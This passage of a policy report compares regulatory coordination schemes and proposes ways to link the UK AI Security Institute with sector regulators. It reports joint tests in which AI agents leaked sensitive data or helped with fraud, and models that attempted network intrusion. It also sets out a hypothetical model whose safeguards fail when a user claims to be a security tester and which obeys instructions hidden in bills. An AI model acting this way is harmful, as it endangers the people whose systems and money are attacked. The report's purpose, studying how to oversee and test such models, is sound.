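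The taskforce gives the example of asbestos removal from an old reactor at Winfrith in Dorset. The work had gone on for four years under an approved plan. After a change of regulators, the site lost its approval and had to get an extra asbestos licence, though its contractor already held one. The taskforce says that the work did not change. The delay lasted 12 months and cost about £8.5 million. At Sellafield, by contrast, senior people from six organisations have met quarterly since 2014 to remove obstacles to cleaning up the site, and the taskforce credits them with real progress. It thinks the group worked because everyone agreed that the clean-up was urgent.

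The taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members, chaired by the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who also runs ONR. The existing regulators would continue their work, but the Commission would share their powers and have the final say on major decisions. It could settle disputes, hold public hearings and tell regulators how to handle an application, all within time limits. ONR would still take day-to-day decisions about existing plants. Because the Commission needs an Act of Parliament, the taskforce wanted ONR to become the default lead regulator in the meantime.

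Ministers accepted both ideas in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). The body they describe is slightly narrower than the one the taskforce proposed. It would resolve issues that regulators cannot agree on, and ministers expect it to be fully working by summer 2028. They also promised that ONR would be the single point of contact on significant projects from March 2026. ONR's *Taskforce update* (2026) calls this a first step towards the Commission.

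The evidence for the Commission is weaker than the taskforce's confidence suggests. To let people speak openly, Fingleton did not cite the submissions and documents behind the case studies, so outsiders can't tell how often disputes between regulators caused the delays. The taskforce also blamed slow ministers, excessive caution and companies with little reason to cut costs. Most of the factors ONR lists as determining the length of a design assessment concern the company, such as how finished its design is and whether its documents arrive on time, and a commission would not speed up late documents.

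Most of the objections the taskforce recorded were to merging regulators. It considered moving the Environment Agency's control of radioactive substances to ONR. Opponents said that the overlap there caused few problems, that the agency's other staff would lose touch with nuclear sites, and that the move would disrupt an organisation already going through major change. They also said that a single decision-making body might make the transfer unnecessary, which is an argument for the Commission. As a compromise, the taskforce recommended giving ONR the same powers over these substances as the agency, so that the two could agree who leads at each site.

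Others worried that ONR would lose independence if it reported to a department that promotes nuclear power. A similar worry applies to the Commission, which would have a duty to promote speed and low cost, although its main duty would be to protect people and enable nuclear power responsibly. Its chair would also run one of the regulators whose disputes it settles. The taskforce proposes that a deputy chief inspector preside when there is a conflict, but in a dispute between ONR and the Environment Agency, the agency may not see a deputy as much more neutral.

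If the Commission can overrule the Environment Agency's decision to block a project, the public loses one chance to catch a mistake, which gives people who want several independent overseers another reason for concern. In European data protection, the power to overrule a lead regulator led to heavier fines, but a commission that has to promote speed might more often overrule the stricter regulator.

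### The DRCF pilot beside the two older arrangements

| | DRCF pilot | FDA combination products | UK reactor design assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the lead? | The regulators, among themselves | OCP, by a rule about how the product works | Each regulator covers its own subject; since March 2026 ONR is the default contact for significant projects |
| Do time limits bind? | No; the eight-week target was indicative | Yes, for the assignment; after 60 days the company's choice takes effect | No; the regulators agree targets with the company |
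| How do they resolve disagreement? | By negotiating until everyone approves | OCP picks the lead, which consults the other centres and then decides | By negotiation, until the planned Commission opens |
| Who signs? | Every regulator involved, each responsible for its own part | OCP signs the assignment and the lead centre the decision on the product | ONR and the Environment Agency sign separate documents |
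| What can the firm rely on? | Informal advice that does not prevent enforcement | A binding assignment, and later permission to sell if the lead centre grants it | The regulators' conclusions on the design, but no permission to build |

OCP's 60 days is much shorter than the pilot's 93 to 169, but OCP answers an easier question. It only decides which centre leads and whether the product counts as a drug, a device or something else. The review that follows takes far longer, with an FDA goal of ten months for a standard new drug application. The pilot's regulators had to explain how several sets of law applied to a product. It would be fairer to compare OCP's 60 days with the time those regulators took to decide who should answer, but the DRCF has not published that figure.

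The three FDA centres also belong to one agency. Its head can order them to cooperate, and Congress can give one office the power to choose between them. The four DRCF regulators have separate statutes and heads, and each must be able to defend its own decisions in court. Britain's nuclear regulators are in the same position, so ministers need an Act of Parliament to create a body that can overrule them.

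### Would this work for AI?

Assigning a lead regulator is probably the easiest part to copy. The insurance assistant's main function is clearly buying insurance, so the finance regulator could lead and consult the data protection and medicines regulators. The lead would stay the same through most updates, because the assistant's main function wouldn't change even if its supplier replaced the underlying model every three months. Only a new feature, such as interpreting the user's symptoms, might call for a different lead.

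However, a rule based on a product's main function can miss its main danger. The assistant's worst behaviour, breaking into insurers' websites, has little to do with how the finance regulator usually supervises a sale. The FDA can assign every drug, device and biological product to a centre with power over it, but British officials trying to assign a frontier model before its release would often find that no regulator had that power. A deadline would at least make them acknowledge this gap within weeks.

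The FDA lets companies choose their own lead centre if it misses its deadline. This would be riskier in AI, where a company might ask for the regulator it expected to be most lenient. The damage is limited at the FDA because any of the three centres can keep an unsafe product off the market. British regulators mostly act on AI after release, so a poor choice of lead would matter more. It would be safer to name a default regulator in advance, as the nuclear sector has done with ONR.

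The FDA's consultations are a useful model for AISI, because a consulted centre can give expert advice without having power over the company. The finance regulator could ask AISI how often a model ignores its instructions, then decide for itself what to do about the product. The American experience suggests that a right to ask isn't enough. AISI would need the firm's technical files from the start, and somebody would have to track the replies, or the advice might arrive after the decision.

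The reactor assessment is harder to copy because it depends on a design that stays the same. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first 29 months. At that pace it would test about 60 more during an assessment as long as the HPR1000's, and by the end few customers would still be using the first of them. Even the two years the nuclear regulators are aiming for would be too long. Regulators would have to assess an AI model in weeks, name the exact version they tested and specify which changes would require a new test.

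Splitting the general questions from the local ones might still save a lot of work. ONR and the Environment Agency assess a reactor design once, and each operator then deals with its own site. AISI could test a model once for the faults that worry every customer, and a hospital's regulators could concentrate on how the hospital uses it. The analogy is limited because every buyer of a reactor uses it for much the same purpose, while a bank and a hospital may connect the same model to very different tools. A model that behaves well when it can only write text might behave badly once it can make payments, so the general test could not replace a test of the product.

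AI developers also have less reason than reactor makers to volunteer for assessment. Reactor makers go through years of optional assessment because their customers cannot build without a licence, and an early verdict makes that licence easier to get. A frontier developer needs no British licence to release a model, so it would gain only AISI's help in finding faults.

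## Joint advice and testing across borders

A developer usually releases a frontier model in many countries at once, so a British front door could provide only part of the advice it needs. Financial regulators have tried sharing a front door between countries, but only two of the 82 applications led to a live test. Medicines agencies in Europe and the US run a smaller scheme that works better, partly because each agency gives its own answer. The AI safety institutes have tested models together since 2024, but nobody has had to act on the results.

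### One form for 23 financial regulators

In early 2018 the FCA consulted on a "global sandbox", in which a firm could try a product in several countries under each country's regulator. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) took up the idea when it launched in January 2019. It began with 12 members and now has more than 70, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*.

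Seventeen regulators joined a pilot that year, and a firm had to apply separately to each one it wanted to work with. Firms filed four to six applications on average, and some filed 14, according to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020). Officials then had to compare the forms to see whether a firm had given regulators conflicting information.

For the next round, which opened in October 2020, GFIN created a single online form that went to all the regulators. It published a directory of what each regulator offered and gave each firm a lead regulator as its contact. Firms that passed the first assessment wrote one test plan for every country involved. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports that these changes saved work for firms and regulators, but few firms reached a test.

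| | 2019 pilot | 2020–21 round |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that went on to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that reached a live test | 0 | 2 |

None of the eight firms in the pilot produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Some were still developing their products. Others could not find a partner abroad, and a company selling compliance software often had to team up with a regulated financial firm before it could enter a country's sandbox. GFIN had also not defined "cross-border testing", so some firms applied only to get an introduction to a foreign regulator.

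In the second round, most firms failed at the assessment stage because the regulators' entry criteria differed. For example, only some regulators accepted unlicensed firms into their sandboxes. GFIN had warned applicants that it would not harmonise these criteria. Some firms still chose more than a dozen regulators, and some expected the regulators to find partners for them.

Most of the nine firms that got through then withdrew or could not agree a plan with the regulators. The regulators had not settled in advance how to handle confidential data or how much staff time to commit, and GFIN thinks that settling these matters earlier could have prevented delays. The lead regulators carried most of the extra work, across several time zones and during the pandemic.

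GFIN gives two accounts of how many regulators a firm had to satisfy to go forward. In one, the firm had to meet the criteria of every regulator it applied to, and in the other, it had to meet the criteria of more than one. Suppose a firm applies to four regulators, and each independently accepts half of all applicants. The firm has a one in 16 chance of satisfying all four, but an 11 in 16 chance of satisfying at least two. An international front door for AI would lose far fewer applicants if a developer could go ahead with whichever authorities were willing.

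Only one of the two live tests crossed a national border. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company whose software searches corporate filings for signs of fraud or crisis, worked with the securities regulators of four Canadian provinces. The Polish company BR-AG tested sustainability reporting templates with the Bank of Lithuania, which led the test, and authorities from the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. Both products supply information to regulators, so neither test shows how several countries would supervise a product that could lose customers' money.

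Frontier developers would avoid some of these problems, since they have large legal teams and finished products. But the authorities would still have different rules and powers, as the EU's AI Office and AISI do. It is also unclear whether large companies would apply. GFIN's pilot lacked large or international applicants, and GFIN suggested that the application period was too short or the benefit not clear enough.

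### Two medicines agencies, two answers

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have offered parallel scientific advice since 2005. A company developing a medicine can discuss the same questions with both agencies at once, such as whether a planned trial would produce the evidence the agencies need.

Under EMA and FDA's *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice* (2021), a company sends one letter to both agencies. The letter describes the product, lists the questions and authorises the agencies to exchange everything relevant, including trade secrets. Either agency can decline. If both accept, the company sends them a full file. The agencies meet without the company about 35 days after EMA has checked that the file is complete, and then send the company their first comments. All three meet about a month later. EMA sends its written advice within ten days of that meeting,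 and the FDA responds within 30.

Each agency keeps its own opinion and power to approve or reject the medicine. Under the principles, companies should not expect similar advice from the two agencies, although both try to agree. Suppose EMA wants a company to compare its drug with an existing treatment and the FDA wants a comparison with a placebo. The company might run one trial with three groups of patients, which is cheaper than finishing one trial and then learning of the second demand.

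The agencies accepted seven requests in 2020. They took an average of 13 days to accept each one, and companies then needed about 67 days to submit a complete file. For six of the seven, EMA gave its final advice an average of 79 days after that. The seventh took 105 days because it overlapped with EMA's August break. By comparison, the DRCF's quickest reply took 93 days, although its four regulators work in the same country.

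One likely reason is that neither medicines agency has to approve the other's text. They also work to a published timetable, and the company does much of the preparation. The DRCF's applicants often needed help to write a clear question, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the DRCF.

Few companies use the scheme. From 2017 to 2021 the agencies received 37 requests, accepted 26 and completed 22, between four and seven a year. They turned down four because the medicine was at too early a stage, and four because the product included a medical device, on which EMA could not then advise. EMA started 3,578 scientific advice procedures of all kinds in those five years, so parallel advice accounted for about one in 160. A similar pilot for complex generic medicines opened in September 2021 and had completed only two cases after more than two years, according to Citeline's *FDA-EMA Pilot Advice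 Scheme On Complex Generics Sees Slow Uptake*.

Low numbers would matter less for frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. The scheme takes extra staff time at both agencies, so they reserve it mainly for medicines that meet an important need. AI safety institutes could similarly reserve joint work for the most capable models.

### What the safety institutes test together

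The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have published three joint exercises, all mainly about how to test models.

The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The three teams then compared their code and found differences in how it read the model's answers and how much it let the model write (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

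On a reading comprehension test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The US scored it at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. If the US and the UK had both set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK. A developer could reasonably complain, and a regulator in either country could be misled about the model.

The scoring error in the first exercise also supports having several separate overseers. Singapore's team found its mistake because two other teams had done the same work independently. The institutes would do best to agree on what to measure, run the tests separately, and only then compare their code.

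The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea among the other participants. One advantage of an international network is that native speakers can check whether a safeguard that works in English also works in another language, such as Swahili.

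The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. Even in their best languages, the two models behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of the tasks. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the highest rates were about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much riskier agents are.

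The institutes also tried using other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. These judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. In separate hacking tests, agents ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A low score might therefore result from a broken test, and it would be dangerous to treat it as evidence that the model is safe.

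The institutes did not name the agents in this exercise, so a hospital choosing between the two could not have used the results. Withholding the names was reasonable for research on methods, but a front door would have to pass them to the regulators who need them.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network concentrated on the science of testing, and the UK became its coordinator for 2026. In July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting, the network completed its first guidance on good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*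 (2026) says this guidance is for outside evaluators and that guidance on testing agents should follow.

### Joint British and American tests

The UK and US have gone further than the wider network by testing specific models and naming them publicly. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, their AI safety institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. This is much like parallel scientific advice, except that the medicines agencies later decide whether the product goes on sale.

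The institutes tested an early version of o1 and warned that results for an updated version might differ. UK AISI published its account on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release, so a bank that adopted the model on the first day could not have consulted the findings.

In July 2026 the two institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to release its parameters for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, which gave companies at most four days' warning before the planned release.

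The institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to hack.

None of these joint results bound a developer or a regulator. OpenAI could have ignored the findings on o1, and a British regulator that read them would still have had to find a breach of its own rules before acting. UK AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

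The EU's AI Office is the network member most able to give a joint test legal effect. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If the Office used the network's methods in one of its own investigations, a developer might have to obey the result, but the order would come from the Office alone.

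Developers still deal with the institutes separately. In May 2026, Microsoft announced separate testing agreements with the British and American institutes, as its *Advancing AI evaluation* explains. A shared form could save a company some work, but it would not help if one government objected to the other seeing the model, as the White House did in September. Stan reports that the White House's request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that the model Anthropic kept from AISI was Mythos 5.1.

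### Who would sign an international agreement?

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, while Buza and Yönt Gökcen count 20 governments and the EU. The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance.

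Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the call for compulsory testing, but the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. The non-signatories include at least four of the ten members of the institutes' network, which already test models together. The signatories can still set conditions for their own markets, as the EU already does, but companies build most of the leading models in countries that did not sign.

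At the UN on the same day, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also said the US government would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Trump's position on rules within the US may be less firm. According to The Straits Times, his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But a national duty to report would help British regulators only if American officials shared the reports with them.

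On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, with the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The countries behind the September call, which the UK did not sign, also asked for incident reporting and independent safety checks.

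One clear advantage of the G20 is that its members include all six countries named above as missing from the call. Norway, whose prime minister heads the list of signatories, is not a member. But G20 leaders normally agree their declarations by consensus, and no court enforces them. The US could refuse to sign, or accept only wording that requires nothing new of its companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on limits to prevent a loss of control, but needs both the US and China to join.

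An agreement on incident reporting may be easier to reach than one on independent checks, because a government can share a report without letting foreign officials examine an unreleased model. Independent checks would also require a body with the right to carry them out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If ministers keep to that order, Britain could sign an agreement promising independent checks while AISI still needed each developer's permission to carry them out.

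## Four designs for linking AI safety institutes with sector regulators

Britain could link AISI with its sector regulators in four ways without waiting for the G20. The cheapest is a directory showing firms whom to contact. The others are a joint advice service with AISI as its technical adviser, a shared case file with a lead regulator and a deadline, and a statutory frontier regulator that must consult the other regulators. A hypothetical case shows what each would change.

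Suppose an American developer plans to release a frontier model in 21 days. AISI is testing it by agreement and finds that the model takes over a simulated company network without human help in six of ten attempts. Its safeguards also fail when a user claims to be a security tester. Two companies that don't know about these findings will start using the model on release day. A British payments company will put it into an app that pays household bills, and a health software company will use it to read patients' letters and book their appointments.

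The findings point to two dangers. Criminals could use the model to attack anybody, and the two products would give the model, which is good at breaking into systems, a login to payment accounts and patient records. Sector regulators have powers over the products, but no British authority has power over the model's release.

The table sets out one workable version of each design.

| | Directory | Joint advice service | Shared case file | Frontier regulator |
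|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters? | Any firm with a question | Firms building on frontier models, and developers that want advice | A firm, AISI or a regulator can open a case | Large developers, because the law requires it |
| What do the bodies share? | The firm's own description | The firm's application, and AISI's results if the developer agrees | Test results, product plans and each regulator's view | Whatever the regulator demands, including access to the model |
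| What is the information gateway? | None needed | Written consent from the firm and the developer | A new legal provision naming AISI and the regulators | The statute that creates the regulator |
| Who decides? | Nobody; each body replies for itself | Each regulator, on its own rules | The lead regulator, within its existing powers | The frontier regulator on the model, and sector regulators on products |
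| What if they disagree? | The firm has to notice | The reply sets out both views | Any regulator affected may object, and a standing panel decides | The frontier regulator publishes its reasons for rejecting advice |
| What if they are late? | The firm chases each body | The firm gets whichever answers are ready | The case goes to the panel | The developer may release, unless the regulator has used its one extension |

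### A directory that routes enquiries

A directory needs a form, a list of contacts and a few officials who know the boundaries between regulators' remits. The payments company would describe its app and learn within a day or two that it should speak to the FCA and the ICO. The health company would get the names of the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and the ICO. Five officials at an assumed £80,000 each, including overheads, would cost £400,000 a year, about 40% of what the DRCF's pilot cost in its delivery year.

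The companies would ask about consent and record-keeping, and the regulators would answer. AISI would not pass on its findings, so the model would come out on day 21 without any of the companies or regulators knowing about the simulated attacks.

Another weakness, which the US experience with CAISI shows, is that developers can be officially directed to an office that does not make the decision. The centre's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial systems, a role the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it. On 5 May 2026, NIST said that it had renegotiated the centre's earlier testing agreements to reflect his directives. Four weeks later, the president's order made the NSA, not the centre, responsible for deciding which models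 count as covered.

The administration then planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to an October report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that one director lasted days in April and the next a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear political interference in its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it attention and money.

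A directory is therefore most likely to fail by going out of date and sending firms to an office that no longer has authority. Congress could make the contact point harder to move by establishing it in statute. H.R. 9363, as published by the House Science Committee (2026), would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of becoming law. Even then, a president could leave the centre in place and give the important decisions to another agency.

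### Joint advice with AISI as technical adviser

In a joint advice service, AISI would answer factual questions about models and the regulators would apply the law. For example, the FCA could ask how often a model obeys instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a bill. AISI would reply with a rate, the test conditions and the exact version it tested. It would not sign the final answer, so it would not add to the approvals that slowed the pilot.

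The payments company can agree to share its own plans, but AISI would also need the developer's permission to share its results, because it got them through confidential access granted by the developer. If the developer refused, AISI's staff would have to discuss the app with the other officials without mentioning the most important thing they knew about it. The company might take their silence as reassurance. To reduce that risk, every reply could carry a standard warning that AISI may hold relevant results it cannot share.

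Speed is a bigger problem. The DRCF's pilot took 93 to 169 days to reply, so a firm that applied on the day of AISI's discovery would get an answer 72 to 148 days after the release. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, roughly one model every two weeks, Google would release six more models while a firm waited for the pilot's quickest reply and 12 while it waited for the slowest.

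Some advice stays valid when a new model comes out. Whether a company needs authorisation to pay customers' bills doesn't depend on which version of Gemini it uses, but the rate at which the model obeys hidden instructions does. The service could therefore send the legal and technical answers separately, with the model version and a date on the technical one. The regulators could also be required to send whatever was ready after ten working days, so that the payments company would have at least part of its answer a week before launch.

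The pilot cost about £1 million to run for its delivery year. Adding five AISI specialists, at an assumed £150,000 each, would raise the annual cost to about £1.8 million. The most likely failure is that an answer arrives after the launch or leaves out the most important finding.

Executive Order 14409 takes a similar approach to computer security, with "trusted partners" who receive a model before others do. The White House also told officials to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. In the hypothetical case, the payments company and some hospitals might get the model before criminals did and use it to find security holes in their own systems. That would protect them from outside attackers as well as from their own products, which legal advice can't do.

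But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers sharing models with foreign governments. This makes it hard for companies to plan. AISI would also need to know whether developers can share models with it before promising British regulators anything. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are under review.

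### A shared case file with a lead regulator and a deadline

The case file would hold one record for each version of a model, with AISI's results, the products that depend on it and each regulator's concerns. If the supplier changed the model, AISI would mark which results still applied. The regulators would work from the same facts, but each would write down its first opinion before reading the others', to keep one regulator's mistake from spreading.

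The developer's consent is too weak a basis for sharing results, because the developer could withdraw it as soon as the findings became embarrassing. Parliament would have to pass a law allowing AISI to send results to the regulators and the regulators to reply. Goodwill between AISI and the FCA isn't enough, because FCA staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose a firm's confidential information outside the routes the law permits.

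A rule would assign the lead regulator by each product's main function. The FCA would lead on the bill-paying app. The health software is harder to assign, because a program that only reads letters and books appointments may not count as a medical device, in which case the MHRA could not lead. The rule would need a default, which here might be the ICO because the software handles patients' records.

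An ordinary timetable might give the lead ten working days to draft a decision, the others five to object and the panel five to settle any dispute. That totals four weeks, a week more than remains before the release. The scheme would also need an urgent track, with three working days for the draft, two for objections and two for the panel. Those seven days would leave more than a week before the release.

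On that track, the FCA might let the app launch on condition that customers confirm every payment and that the model cannot reach the company's internal systems. The ICO might object that the FCA had ignored what household bills reveal about people's health, and the panel might add a limit on how long the app keeps the bills. Both products would be safer, but the model would still come out on day 21 because a file gives no one new powers. The regulators could at least warn banks and hospitals to repair their systems first.

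Twenty staff at an assumed £100,000 each would cost £2 million a year, on top of a secure computer system and the regulators' time. A file describing the weaknesses of unreleased models would also be a target for theft. The Congressional Research Service raises the same worry about the sensitive details that the June order would concentrate in federal systems. AISI could limit the damage from a theft by keeping the attack methods to itself and recording in the file only what the model can do and under what conditions.

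The design is more likely to fail because developers stop giving AISI the information that makes the file useful than because of procedural problems. Procedural failure is unlikely, since regulators can learn to meet a timetable.

### A frontier regulator that must consult the others

Under a statutory regulator, the developer would have had to give notice perhaps 30 days before release. After seeing the test results, the regulator would give the FCA, the MHRA, the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre five working days to comment. It could then block the release until the developer repaired the safeguards. If the repair took three weeks and retesting took another, British customers would get the model at least a week late.

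The duty to consult matters because the regulator might not know what problems a delay would cause. For example, the health company could be replacing an old booking system that shuts down on day 21. The Care Quality Commission would be more likely to know that and could ask for time to keep the old system running. A duty to publish reasons would make it harder for the regulator to ask for such advice and then ignore it.

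A British order would not stop the developer from releasing the model elsewhere. A criminal abroad could then use it to attack a British hospital whose security staff had no access to it. Blocking the release would protect people from the two products but might leave them more exposed to outside attackers, unless the regulator gave security teams early access to the model.

The nearest American equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make the rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold officials could change (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The largest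 developers would have to hire the auditors. An audit would examine a company's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so a company could pass because its procedures were good even if its latest model had a serious fault.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. This power is much narrower than approving each release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by the same sponsors defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Under a test like that, the secretary would have to argue that success in six of ten simulated attacks showed an imminent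 risk of harm on that scale, and a court might disagree.

Critics doubt that the new office would be ready. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, yet gives its holder 180 days to set up all the required rules and reporting systems. The most likely way for any new regulator to fail is that the law binds companies before there are enough skilled staff to enforce it. Releases then wait in a queue, or the regulator approves them without proper review.

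The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an enlarged CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Most of the money would go on testing and secure computing. Britain already pays for much of this through AISI, so its extra spending would be mainly on inspectors, lawyers and appeals. A hundred extra staff at an assumed £120,000 each would cost £12 million a year.

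American legislators have also moved testing and oversight further apart. Under the June draft, CAISI would have received developers' accident reports and licensed their auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill gives both jobs to the new under secretary. H.R. 9363 puts its testing centre under another official, the under secretary for standards and innovation. If Congress passed both bills, one under secretary would oversee testing and another enforcement, but both would answer to the commerce secretary.

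### Will developers tell a tester less?

A developer can simply give AISI the ordinary version of a model for a week, but AISI finds more faults if the developer also switches off the safeguards, shares its own test results and lets its engineers describe the behaviour that worries them. If AISI's findings go to a body that can fine the developer or delay its product, however, the developer's lawyers will advise it to hand over only what it must.

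Suppose a model has ten serious faults. AISI finds eight if the developer helps generously, but only five if the developer knows that an enforcer will see the results. The enforcer gets 90% of the faults it hears about repaired, or 4.5 on average. If AISI keeps its findings private and the developer voluntarily repairs three-quarters of them, six faults are fixed, so privacy is safer. If the developer repairs only half, four are fixed, and telling the enforcer is slightly better. With these numbers, the two policies are equal when developers voluntarily repair about 56% of the faults AISI finds. AISI is in a good position to know the real percentage, and publishing it would do more to settle the argument than further speculation about developers' attitudes.

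With a strict wall, AISI would tell enforcers nothing. Developers would have the most reason to be open with AISI, but the FCA would let the bill-paying app launch while another part of the government knew that the app's model could break into networks. If customers then lost money, ministers would have to explain why nobody had warned the FCA. A wall would also end AISI's talks with Ofcom.

The law could instead let AISI share findings but limit what regulators do with them. The FCA could use a finding to warn a payments company or demand further tests, but not as evidence for fining the developer. If the FCA later fined the developer on evidence it had gathered itself, the developer would argue that officials had known where to look only because of AISI. A careless company might also tell AISI about every fault to stop regulators from acting on any of them. The law would therefore have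 to protect the test report without protecting the faults it describes, and courts would spend years working out how to separate the two.

A duty to pass on serious findings would prevent anyone from withholding a dangerous result. But it would make developers somewhat less candid when candour matters most, because a developer that suspected a serious fault would have the most to lose by helping AISI find it. AISI staff might also be tempted to describe a serious finding as just short of serious to keep the developer's goodwill. A measurable threshold would make that harder, such as the model completing a standard simulated attack without human help at least once in ten attempts.

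A narrow duty to share findings could be combined with limits on how they are used. In the hypothetical case, AISI would have to tell the FCA, the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre within a day or two that the model had passed the threshold, but not how to reproduce the attack. The FCA could restrict the app, and nobody could fine the developer based on AISI's report. The developer would still dislike the delay to its customer's launch, but it would have less reason to hide the fault than if it risked a penalty. It could still refuse testing unless AISI had a legal right of access.

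Events in the United States in June 2026 showed how a tester's position changes when another part of government has power over developers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the White House order on voluntary access, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

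Conner, who also wrote that article, thinks the episode left the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, so it kept sharing at least some information after seeing a rival punished. But one company's public statement doesn't show how candid it was. OpenAI may also have cooperated because refusing looked more dangerous. That motive would not apply to AISI, since Britain has no comparable power over American models.

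### Evaluators who work inside the laboratories

All four designs start only when an application, a model or a legal notice arrives. Some outside evaluators now go to the developer instead. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

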